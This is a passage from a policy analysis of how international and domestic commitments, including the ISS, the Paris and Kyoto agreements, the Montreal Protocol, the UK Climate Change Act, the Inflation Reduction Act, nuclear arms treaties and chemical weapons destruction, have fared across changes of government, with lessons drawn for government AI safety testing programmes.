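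Supporters can reply that Congress preserved skills and equipment that the country later needed. Donald Trump made the Moon NASA's goal again in December 2017, and the rocket and capsule became central to the new programme. That was luck, because the 2010 law had protected the contracts whether or not a later president wanted to go to the Moon. The law also tied NASA to expensive technology. In 2022, the inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion.

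### Crises with Russia

The United States retired its shuttles in July 2011 and then relied on Russia to carry its astronauts, at prices that rose above $70 million a seat. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. In May a Russian deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, said that Russia would not accept the US proposal to keep using the station after 2020. Nine months later the Russian space agency backed using the station until about 2024.

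Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, suggested that the station could fall out of orbit without Russia. The station relied mainly on Russian engines to stay at the right height, while American solar panels supplied power to the Russian section. The historian John Logsdon had already described the two halves as "mutually interdependent" in Smithsonian magazine. Despite the war, the agencies agreed to another barter in July 2022, under which they would carry each other's crew members without payment. Rogozin's successor announced that month that Russia would leave after 2024, but in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

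Dependence on Russia did not save every joint project. The European Space Agency had planned to send a rover to Mars on a Russian rocket, with a Russian landing platform, but it suspended the cooperation in March 2022 and put the rover in storage. The delay was expensive but endangered nobody, whereas a sudden split on the station could have endangered its crew. Dependence seems to protect cooperation best when a break would immediately harm both sides.

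Mutual dependence also gives each side a reason to find an alternative. NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts, and SpaceX began doing so in 2020. By 2022 the United States could reach the station without Russia, so this dependence was already weaker than in 2014.

### Retirement plans

Bush had planned to end US use of the station in 2016. Obama extended it to 2020 in the same budget that proposed cancelling Constellation, and later laws extended it to 2024 and then 2030. By June 2026 NASA and Congress were planning to keep it until at least 2032, according to Turner (2026), in *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*. The ageing station's leaks complicated those plans.

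NASA has also prepared to retire the station. In June 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a vehicle that will push the station into the Pacific around 2030, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX won a NASA contract worth up to $843 million* (2026). In October 2026 it asked companies for proposals to develop commercial replacements, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026).

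### Applying the lesson to safety programmes

An AI testing programme would lack most of these supports. In the mid-1990s the station had a budget of about $2.1 billion a year and, by NASA's estimate, supported 75,000 jobs. At the same ratio, the $10 million a year that the US AI centre receives would support about 360 jobs, fewer than one for each of the 435 House districts. Even a much larger centre could hardly build, through jobs alone, the kind of constituency that policy feedback theory describes.

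An AI testing office is also easy to close. NASA needs a purpose-built spacecraft to end the station safely, and ending it abruptly would endanger the crew. By contrast, if a government stopped testing AI models, nothing visible might happen for years. Foreign partners would make closure harder only if they relied on the office for something they could not quickly replace, such as test results they used in their own decisions. Joint AI projects modelled on large science programmes could create more jobs and shared equipment, but their contractors would have a stake in continued construction, not necessarily in safety.

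The station also changed as the programme survived. Its first permanent crew arrived almost 17 years after the programme began. By 2005 Congress had provided about $35 billion, and construction was only half finished. Smith told a congressional hearing covered by AIP that the 1984 plan had included eight functions, among them an observatory and a place to assemble and service spacecraft. By 2005 the Bush administration wanted to limit US research on board to work that would help people travel to the Moon and Mars.

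A laboratory can lose several of its planned functions and still do useful research. A safety office can give up less to survive, because if it kept its budget and staff by dropping the tests that companies or ministers disliked, it would no longer do the job it was created to do.

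## Climate treaties and climate laws

Since joining the Paris climate agreement, the United States has left or rejoined it every time the White House changed parties. Barack Obama joined, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Schonhardt (2026) noted in *So long, Paris* that no other country has quit twice.

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, obliges each member to set a target for its own greenhouse gas emissions, report on its progress and set a new target every five years. It does not oblige members to meet their targets. The Obama administration relied on this when it treated the agreement as an executive agreement and joined without a Senate vote.

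| Step | First membership | Second membership |
|---|---|---|
| President accepts the agreement | 3 September 2016 | 20 January 2021 |
| It takes effect for the United States | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump announces withdrawal | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Membership ends | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |

The Paris Agreement's exit clause explains why the first US withdrawal took more than three years and the second only one. Under the clause, quoted in the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025), a country can't give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and it leaves a year after giving notice. Obama joined shortly before leaving office, so this four-year minimum covered almost all of Trump's first term. The withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election,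 which Biden won, and the United States was out of the agreement for only 107 days.

By 2025 the three-year waiting period had ended, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal a week after taking office. The waiting period therefore delays a new leader only if the country joined less than three years before that leader took office. If a new president rejoined in 2029, the waiting period would end in 2032, and the president inaugurated in January 2033 could give notice immediately.

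Trump could have avoided the clause in 2017 by withdrawing the United States from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Any country that leaves the convention automatically leaves Paris too. The convention's own three-year waiting period had expired in the 1990s, so he could have left both within a year, but he chose the slower route of withdrawing from Paris alone.

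### Leaving the underlying convention

In his second term Trump chose to leave the convention too, listing it among 66 international bodies in his order of 7 January 2026, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The United Nations received formal notice on 27 February, so US membership ends on 27 February 2027, according to its notice *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

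This step may be harder to reverse. Only members of the convention can join Paris, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that approval still counts. Jean Galbraith argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that a president can generally use the Senate's original consent to rejoin a treaty that an earlier president left. If that argument is wrong, rejoining would require a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

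At the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, US lawmakers and governors promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Democrats had just won that month's congressional elections, but Congress can't bring the country back by itself. The US withdrawal from the UN climate convention will take effect almost two years before the next presidential inauguration.

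### What other members did

No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after either withdrawal. Nicaragua and Syria joined in 2017, after Trump announced the first withdrawal, and Turkey ratified the agreement in 2021. Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro threatened to leave but stayed. When the second US withdrawal took effect, the only other countries outside the agreement were Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to Harvard's environmental law programme, EELP. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that departures by powerful members encourage others to leave, so this is a better result than one would expect.

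Other countries, led by China, have also kept building renewable energy and making climate promises (Sadasivam, 2025). Much of the investment would probably have happened without the agreement, because solar panels and batteries had become cheap.

Paris is also easy to stay in, because each member chooses its own target. This fits Koremenos's objection that a permanent agreement may last because it requires little of its members. Only 13 of 195 members submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline, but many had also been late in the previous round, so the US withdrawal alone can't explain the delay.

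The clearest damage was to funding. Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt, but had paid only $1 billion when he left office. Trump stopped the payments. Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more, and in 2025 Trump cancelled the $4 billion still outstanding. The remaining members kept the agreement in force, but poorer countries did not get that $4 billion.

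### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits, which the Paris Agreement does not, but Canada did not meet its limit. A Liberal government ratified the protocol in 2002 and promised that average emissions between 2008 and 2012 would be 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but did little to reach that target. Emissions were far above the 1990 level by 2006, when Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office and made clear that they would not meet the target.

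Harper had no majority at first, and in 2007 the opposition parties passed an act requiring the government to produce a plan for complying. The government published a plan that openly fell short. An environmental group sued, but the Federal Court ruled in 2008 that judging the plan was Parliament's job. The Conservatives won a majority in May 2011, gave notice of withdrawal that December and repealed the act in 2012. Canada left the protocol on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended.

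The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target gave Canada a reason to leave. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, with 30 per cent added. If its limit was 100 million tonnes and it emitted 120 million, it would owe 26 million tonnes. A country that left before the final accounts owed nothing. So the penalty could work only if a country lost more by leaving than by making up the excess, which wasn't true of Canada.

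Turnover was only partly to blame. The government that made the promise had fallen so far behind on it that the Conservatives could have met the target they inherited only by buying large quantities of foreign emission credits.

### Why the Montreal Protocol lasted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also has binding limits. Every UN member state has joined it, and the United States has stayed in through seven changes of president.

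Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without starting a new treaty. They try to agree unanimously, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit then binds every member without national ratification, so a government that objects can lawfully escape it only by leaving the protocol. Adding a new chemical does require ratification. The original text required only a halving of the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by the late 1990s. In 1990 members agreed that rich countries would phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

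Leaving the Montreal Protocol is expensive because members are barred from trading the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls with non-members. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer places to buy or sell them. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that has paid out more than $4 billion towards their costs.

Industry also had a reason to support the protocol. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making them. It was developing substitutes that it could sell at higher prices, and a worldwide phase-out would guarantee a market for them.

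Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) show how much this support can matter under a hostile president. They replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners but are powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020, less than two months after taking the United States out of Paris, Trump signed a law to cut them by 85 per cent. American manufacturers had lobbied for the law because they already had replacements to sell. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the protocol covering HFCs by 69 votes to 27, more support than any broader climate treaty could have expected. In 2025 Trump's second administration proposed relaxing some of the law's deadlines but did not propose repeal.

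Still, the protocol's design was only part of the reason it succeeded. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, good substitutes arrived quickly, and the threat of skin cancer was easy to explain to voters. There was also some cheating. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government stepped up enforcement.

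### How the UK Climate Change Act works

National laws can also bind later governments. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 became a model for many others, and 69 countries had similar laws by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025). The Act works in five steps.

1. It sets a target for 2050. This soon became an 80 per cent cut from the 1990 level, and in 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised it to 100 per cent, or "net zero", which means that any remaining emissions must be balanced by removals from the atmosphere.
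2. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends a limit on emissions for each five-year period. Such a limit is called a carbon budget.
3. Ministers propose a budget about twelve years before the period starts. They may depart from the committee's advice, but both houses of Parliament must approve the figure, as ECIU's *debate on Carbon Budget 7* explains.
4. Ministers must prepare policies capable of meeting the budget and publish a plan. They decide which policies to use.
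5. The committee reports on progress every year. The government has to respond, but it does not have to do what the committee recommends.

In June 2026 the energy secretary, Miliband (2026), proposed the latest budget, a limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. Britain will hold at least two general elections before that period starts. During the debate a junior minister, Katie White, spoke of the temptation to leave hard decisions to "another Parliament, another Government or another generation", according to Westminster Brief (2026). A distant budget doesn't remove that temptation, because the ministers who set it will probably never have to meet it. The required plan and the yearly reports are meant to make those ministers bear part of the burden sooner.

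Ministers can set limits this early because a tonne of carbon dioxide, unlike an AI model, will be the same in 2042 as it is now.

Courts can enforce the duty to plan. The High Court ruled the Conservative government's plan for the sixth budget unlawful in July 2022 because it gave too little detail, and ruled against the revised plan in May 2024. Both times, the remedy was a new plan. The Labour government elected later that year inherited the court's deadline along with the budget. This remedy is stronger than anything Canada's courts offered, but judges still can't make a government carry out the measures in a plan, such as insulating houses.

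### What the Act changed

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, interviewed people who had worked with the Act. Most thought it had made climate policy better informed and more forward-looking, and had set a firm long-term direction. They disagreed about whether it protected policy from political backsliding.

The Act's influence is easiest to trace in electricity. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) cite earlier studies that credit it with speeding up the move away from fossil fuels in power generation, and say that the committee's recommendations played a key role in the 2013 electricity market reform. That reform offered long-term contracts to wind farms and other low-carbon generators. Such contracts help the policy last because a later government can change a target more easily than it can break an agreement with an investor.

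It is uncertain how much of the fall in British emissions the Act caused. Emissions were already falling before 2008, partly because gas was replacing coal, and the financial crisis made the first carbon budget much easier to meet. European rules and a domestic carbon tax also helped to lower emissions. Interviews can show how the Act changed the work of government, but the people who know the Act best often helped to create or run it, so they may not be impartial.

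The Act also left room for governments to weaken individual policies. In 2015, David Cameron's government cancelled a £1 billion carbon capture competition and a zero-carbon standard for new homes. Rishi Sunak's government delayed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035. Both governments left the carbon budgets in place.

LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024) drew on 73 expert interviews in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand and concluded that such laws were delivering on several of their aims. New Zealand's parliament passed its law almost unanimously in 2019, with an independent commission modelled on Britain's. In 2025 a government led by the National Party, which had voted for the law, kept the framework but decided to cut the 2050 methane reduction target from 24–47 per cent to 14–24 per cent.

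### The end of cross-party support in Britain

The British Act grew out of competition between the parties. Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, called for a climate law in 2006 to improve his party's image, while Tony Blair's Labour government still thought one unnecessary. Labour gave in partly because it did not want to be the only major party against the idea. Cameron even wanted an independent body with power to adjust the targets, but Labour refused. Because Cameron had campaigned for the Act, it did not face a hostile government when he took power in 2010.

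| Commons vote | Conservatives in favour | Conservatives against |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Act, October 2008 | 131 | 5 |
| Seventh carbon budget, June 2026 | 0 | 85 |

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority at the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). She argued that earlier Conservative governments had tried to make the law work and failed, according to AGCC's *Tories vow to rip up laws on net zero*. The party's case, set out in *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025), is partly that legal challenges, which made the Act enforceable, added to the cost of projects such as the HS2 railway and a third runway at Heathrow.

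May called the repeal plan a "retrograde step". Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025) records that Andrew Bowie, a Conservative energy spokesman, confirmed in the Commons that he now wanted to scrap the Act, which his own website praised as a landmark.

Party competition and energy prices help explain the reversal. Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right that promises to abandon net zero, was leading the polls when Badenoch made the pledge. Energy prices had made the cost of living a bigger concern for voters than the climate, and *Cop out?* (Paul 2026) describes the same shift among politicians. In addition, the easiest emissions cuts had already come from power stations, whereas the next ones involve people's cars and boilers.

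The Commons approved the seventh budget by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). All six Reform members who voted opposed it. The previous day, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 for a motion regretting the budget, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Such a motion does not stop an order.

Repeal of the Climate Change Act 2008 has little chance in this Parliament. Christopher Chope, a Conservative backbencher, has put forward a repeal bill (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026), and Bowie was due to propose another on 2 September (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Bills of this kind rarely pass without government help, and Labour holds 403 of the 650 seats. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, has said he is determined to meet the 2050 net zero target (Dennis,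 *Andy Burnham reaffirms commitment to 2050 net zero target*, 2026).

A simple majority could repeal the Act after the next election, which is due by August 2029. The Act has lasted through seven changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party, but none of the new prime ministers wanted to repeal it, so its record is little evidence of how it would fare under one who did.

### Whether beneficiaries saved the Inflation Reduction Act

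The US Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 relied on money instead of targets. It offered tax credits for electric cars, clean power and the factories that make the equipment, as part of a climate and energy package then expected to cost about $370 billion over ten years. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Its supporters hoped, in line with policy feedback theory, that investment in Republican districts would make the law hard to repeal.

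Most of the investment that companies announced was in Republican-held districts. The business group E2 counted 334 large projects announced in the law's first two years, and these districts had about 60 per cent of the projects and 85 per cent of the money. A CNN analysis of a broader set of investments put the Republican share at 78 per cent.

Some Republicans responded as the theory predicts. Eighteen House members asked their leaders in August 2024 not to repeal all the credits, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. But when the House passed a budget bill in May that cut the credits deeply, none of the 21 voted against it. The bill passed 215 to 214, so any supporter could have stopped it by switching sides. Trump signed the final version on 4 July 2025.

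| Tax credit | Before the 2025 law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Until the end of 2032 | Ended in September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency | Into the 2030s | Ended in December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Into the 2030s | Only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or the plant is running by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Construction begun by the end of 2032 | Construction begun by the end of 2027 |
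| New nuclear, geothermal and grid batteries | Into the 2030s | Full credit if construction begins by the end of 2033 |
| Factories making batteries and solar parts | Until the end of 2032 | Mostly kept, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Carbon capture | Construction begun by the end of 2032 | Kept |

Defenders of the feedback theory can argue that the law had too little time. Many factories were still under construction or had only been announced, so they did not yet have workforces to defend them. E2's projects also promised only about 110,000 jobs, an average of some 250 per House district. In a 2023 Washington Post and University of Maryland poll, about seven in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about the law. By contrast, Obama's health insurance law was seven years old and covered about 20 million people when Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017, and they failed because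 three of their own senators voted no.

Another explanation is that party loyalty and the need for budget savings outweighed local interests. Trump had campaigned against the credits, and members who opposed him risked a primary challenger. Republican leaders also needed savings to help pay for tax cuts, and ending the credits was one of the largest available. The bill also contained most of the president's programme, so a member with a local battery factory was not voting on the credits alone.

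The veto points gave little protection either. Democrats had passed the 2022 law through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, with the vice president breaking a tie. Republicans cut back the law in 2025 through the same procedure, again with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Lewis found that US agencies were most at risk in this situation, when the other party controlled the presidency and both houses.

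Yet some beneficiaries did well. The Senate softened the House bill, giving nuclear and geothermal projects more time and wind and solar developers an extra year to start building. Senators from states with large wind industries had pressed for the extra year. Companies that made batteries or captured carbon kept most of their support. This looks like selective feedback, in which organised industries with allies in the governing party save the parts of a law that benefit them while the rest is repealed.

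But Republicans had supported nuclear power and carbon capture long before 2022. Congress created the carbon capture credit in 2008 and expanded it with votes from both parties in 2018. These credits may have survived because the new majority already liked them, regardless of what had been built in its districts. A better test would compare members of the same party who had similar views before 2022 but whose districts received different amounts of investment. Their votes on the final bill can't show whether investment mattered, because almost all of them voted the same way.

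## Arms control agreements and weapons destruction programmes

A US president can withdraw from most nuclear arms treaties with three or six months' notice, far less than the four years the Paris Agreement initially required. Even so, three of the four agreements below outlasted at least two changes of president.

| Agreement | Senate vote | Exit terms | How it ended | Later presidents who kept it |
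|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 88–2 in favour | No end date; six months' notice | US withdrawal, 2002 | 5 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 93–5 in favour | No end date; six months' notice | US withdrawal, 2019 | 4 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 in favour | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five; three months' notice | Expiry, 2026 | 2 |
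| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No vote to approve; 58 of 100 senators tried to advance a resolution against it | None | US departure, 2018 | 0 |

The agreements with the most Senate support outlasted the most presidents, as Martin's theory of treaties would predict. But they are also the oldest, and the Senate approved them when Democrats and Republicans agreed more about foreign policy, so the vote itself may have little to do with how long they lasted.

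All three treaties allowed a country to leave only if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". The country had to give a reason, but nobody had the power to reject it.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles so that neither superpower could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001. In a diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, his government argued that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction.

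Most of the reasons George W. Bush gave in 2001 for withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty predated his presidency. The Soviet Union had dissolved ten years earlier, and Bill Clinton had faced many of the same foreign missile programmes. Clinton tried and failed to get Russia to amend the treaty, and in September 2000 he left the decision on whether to build a missile defence to the next president. Bush called for moving beyond the treaty in May 2001, four months before the attacks of 11 September that he later cited. Senior Democrats opposed the withdrawal. Joe Biden, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, could not see why it was urgent, according to the Acronym Institute.

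The change of president therefore explains the timing well but the long-run outcome less well. Congress had voted by large majorities in 1999 to build a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, and neither Barack Obama nor Biden tried to revive the treaty as president.

Bush also faced few immediate consequences for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia abandoned START II, which had never come into force, but it stayed in the original START treaty and signed a new agreement on reductions in 2002. The more serious consequences may have come later, as Russia developed new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, that Putin has described as a response to US missile defences,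 according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that from 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. Donald Trump said in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

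Russian non-compliance was the official reason for the withdrawal, and it was a real one. In its *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), NATO fully supported the withdrawal and held Russia solely responsible. Trump also complained that China had never joined the treaty and so was free to build the missiles it banned.

But Obama had stayed in the treaty for more than two years after making the accusation, hoping to bring Russia back into compliance. The violation made withdrawal politically easy, because allies who might have objected blamed Russia instead, but it did not make withdrawal unavoidable. The Arms Control Association judged that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement. There is therefore no way to know whether more patience would have worked.

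The United States tested a new ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks of leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the treaty were still gone, and the United States or Russia would have to pay to replace them. A successor can drop a limit on weapons in a day, but reversing their destruction is more expensive.

### New START

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It came into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and its terms, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, let the parties extend it by up to five more years.

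New START's original term ended 16 days after Biden's inauguration. In late 2020 Trump had offered a short extension if Russia accepted a warhead freeze and new verification measures, and Russia refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Biden agreed to the full five-year extension two days before the treaty was due to expire. The change of president saved the commitment, partly because of when the term ended. If the treaty had come into force three weeks earlier, its original term would have ended while Trump was still president.

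Verification under New START broke down before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data about its forces. The United States then withheld its own data. Russia said it would still respect the limits, and US officials saw no large-scale breach, though they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Putin had himself agreed to extend the treaty in 2021, which suggests that the war, not a change of leader, caused the suspension.

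In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

It is hard to say whether a different president would have accepted Putin's offer. The treaty allowed no second extension, so a binding replacement would have needed Russian agreement and, in practice, 67 votes in the Senate. China's growing arsenal had also changed the debate in Washington. In 2023 a bipartisan commission recommended options for expanding US forces, and in 2024 one of Biden's advisers said the country might need more deployed weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* describes a Senate hearing in December 2025 at which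 experts associated with that commission disagreed about the offer. Still, Trump could have accepted an informal one-year freeze without Senate approval.

### What has replaced New START

By December 2026 no binding agreement had replaced New START. Russian officials said in February that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. In May Trump proposed a cap on warheads to Xi Jinping and said he received a positive response, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China has resisted such a cap because it has just over 600 operational warheads by Pentagon estimates, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

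Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and restated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The declaration sets no timetable. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal two-way or three-way arms control talks would begin, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

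Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China had made a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022. He added that the five countries have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without concrete results.

A later president who wanted a new treaty would also have fewer people to negotiate it. The Federation of American Scientists notes funding cuts at the State Department, the intelligence director's office and the office that works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Even with full teams, a new treaty would probably take years to negotiate, whereas Biden extended the old one in two weeks.

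### The Iran nuclear deal

Turnover was most clearly decisive for the 2015 deal with Iran, which limited the country's uranium enrichment and gave inspectors more access in exchange for sanctions relief. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The deal included a procedure for complaints about violations but no rules for leaving.

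Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal and withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles, both of which had been true since the deal was made in 2015. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Trump's administration had twice certified Iran's compliance to Congress in 2017. Hillary Clinton, whom he defeated in the 2016 election, had promised to enforce the deal.

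Obama could not have obtained a treaty instead, since 58 senators opposed the deal.

Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement within a month of taking office, but he could not return to the Iran deal without Iran's consent. Iran had kept to the deal's limits for a year after the US left, then begun to exceed them. Biden's attempt to restore the deal failed in 2022, by which time Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. In June 2025 Trump ordered air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

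### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Koremenos's main example of a fixed term, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament by the nuclear powers. After 25 years, in 1995, members had to hold a conference to extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so it would not expire just because they failed to agree on a new one. A majority of all members could decide for everyone, and national parliaments did not have to ratify the result.

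The United States and its allies wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. Many countries without nuclear weapons preferred to extend it for fixed periods, because each renewal would give them a chance to demand progress on disarmament. Before the final decision, Canada collected signatures from more than 100 of the roughly 180 members in support of an indefinite extension, so opponents knew they would lose a vote.

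The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, then built on South African proposals to assemble a package the doubters could accept. It included stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals such as a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted the package in May 1995 without a vote.

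When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was made permanent in 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their main source of leverage in return for promises they could not enforce. Members completed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it never came into force, and the promised Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction does not exist. Review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. The permanent term also did not keep North Korea in the treaty. North Korea used the three-month exit clause in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

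The treaty has nevertheless remained in force through ten changes of US president. The nuclear powers have had a strong reason to keep it, since it restricts other countries much more than it restricts them. Most other members gain from knowing that their neighbours are under inspection, and neither benefit depends on which party governs.

### A monitoring network without a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and China, India and several others have not ratified it either. Yet an organisation in Vienna has spent almost thirty years building and running the system meant to verify compliance.

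The countries that signed the treaty in 1996 created a preparatory commission to set up the monitoring system. The commission's mandate lasts until the treaty comes into force, so the deadlock has prolonged it. Member countries pay yearly dues, of which the United States owes a little over a fifth. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories worldwide, and about nine tenths of it is running. Seismic stations detect tremors. Underwater microphones pick up explosions in the sea, low-frequency sound detectors pick up explosions in the air, and other stations sample the air for radioactive particles. The Vienna centre combines the readings and sends them to every signatory.

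The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It also tracked the radioactive plume from the 2011 Fukushima accident, and its data help tsunami warning centres.

George W. Bush's administration opposed ratification and stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections, but it continued to fund the monitoring stations. Trump's first administration also announced that it would not seek ratification but kept supporting the network. In 2017, Republicans in Congress proposed a bill to restrict US payments to the organisation, but it exempted the monitoring system. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but said it would keep its stations running.

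Some governments that reject the treaty have supported the network because they want to know about other countries' tests. But the organisation cannot carry out an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, and it has no power to punish anyone. Governments' tolerance of a body that gives them information about their rivals is weak evidence about how they would treat one that could stop their own programmes.

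### Destroying the American chemical arsenal

The United States took 38 years to destroy its chemical weapons, and the work continued through six changes of president, five of them between parties. It is probably the closest historical match to a long technical safety programme, because it was expensive, dangerous if rushed, and of little interest to most voters.

In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy its ageing stockpile of more than 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents at nine sites. The same law allowed for a new generation of chemical weapons, so the original purpose was partly modernisation. George H. W. Bush later gave up the new weapons. In 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, and the treaty made the domestic programme an international obligation.

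| Deadline | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| September 1994 | The act of 1985 |
| 1997, then 1999, then 2004 | Later acts of Congress |
| April 2007 | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| April 2012 | The single five-year extension that the convention allows |
| December 2023 | A later act of Congress |
| 7 July 2023 | Actual completion |

By early 2012 the Army had destroyed about 90 per cent of the stockpile and finished work at seven of the nine sites. The United States and Russia were both behind schedule and about to break the convention by missing its deadline. The other members could have declared them in violation, but voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let destruction continue under inspection and with regular progress reports. Unlike the Kyoto Protocol's penalty, which had given Canada a reason to leave, the vote gave the late countries a reason to stay and finish, though it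 also made the deadline look less serious.

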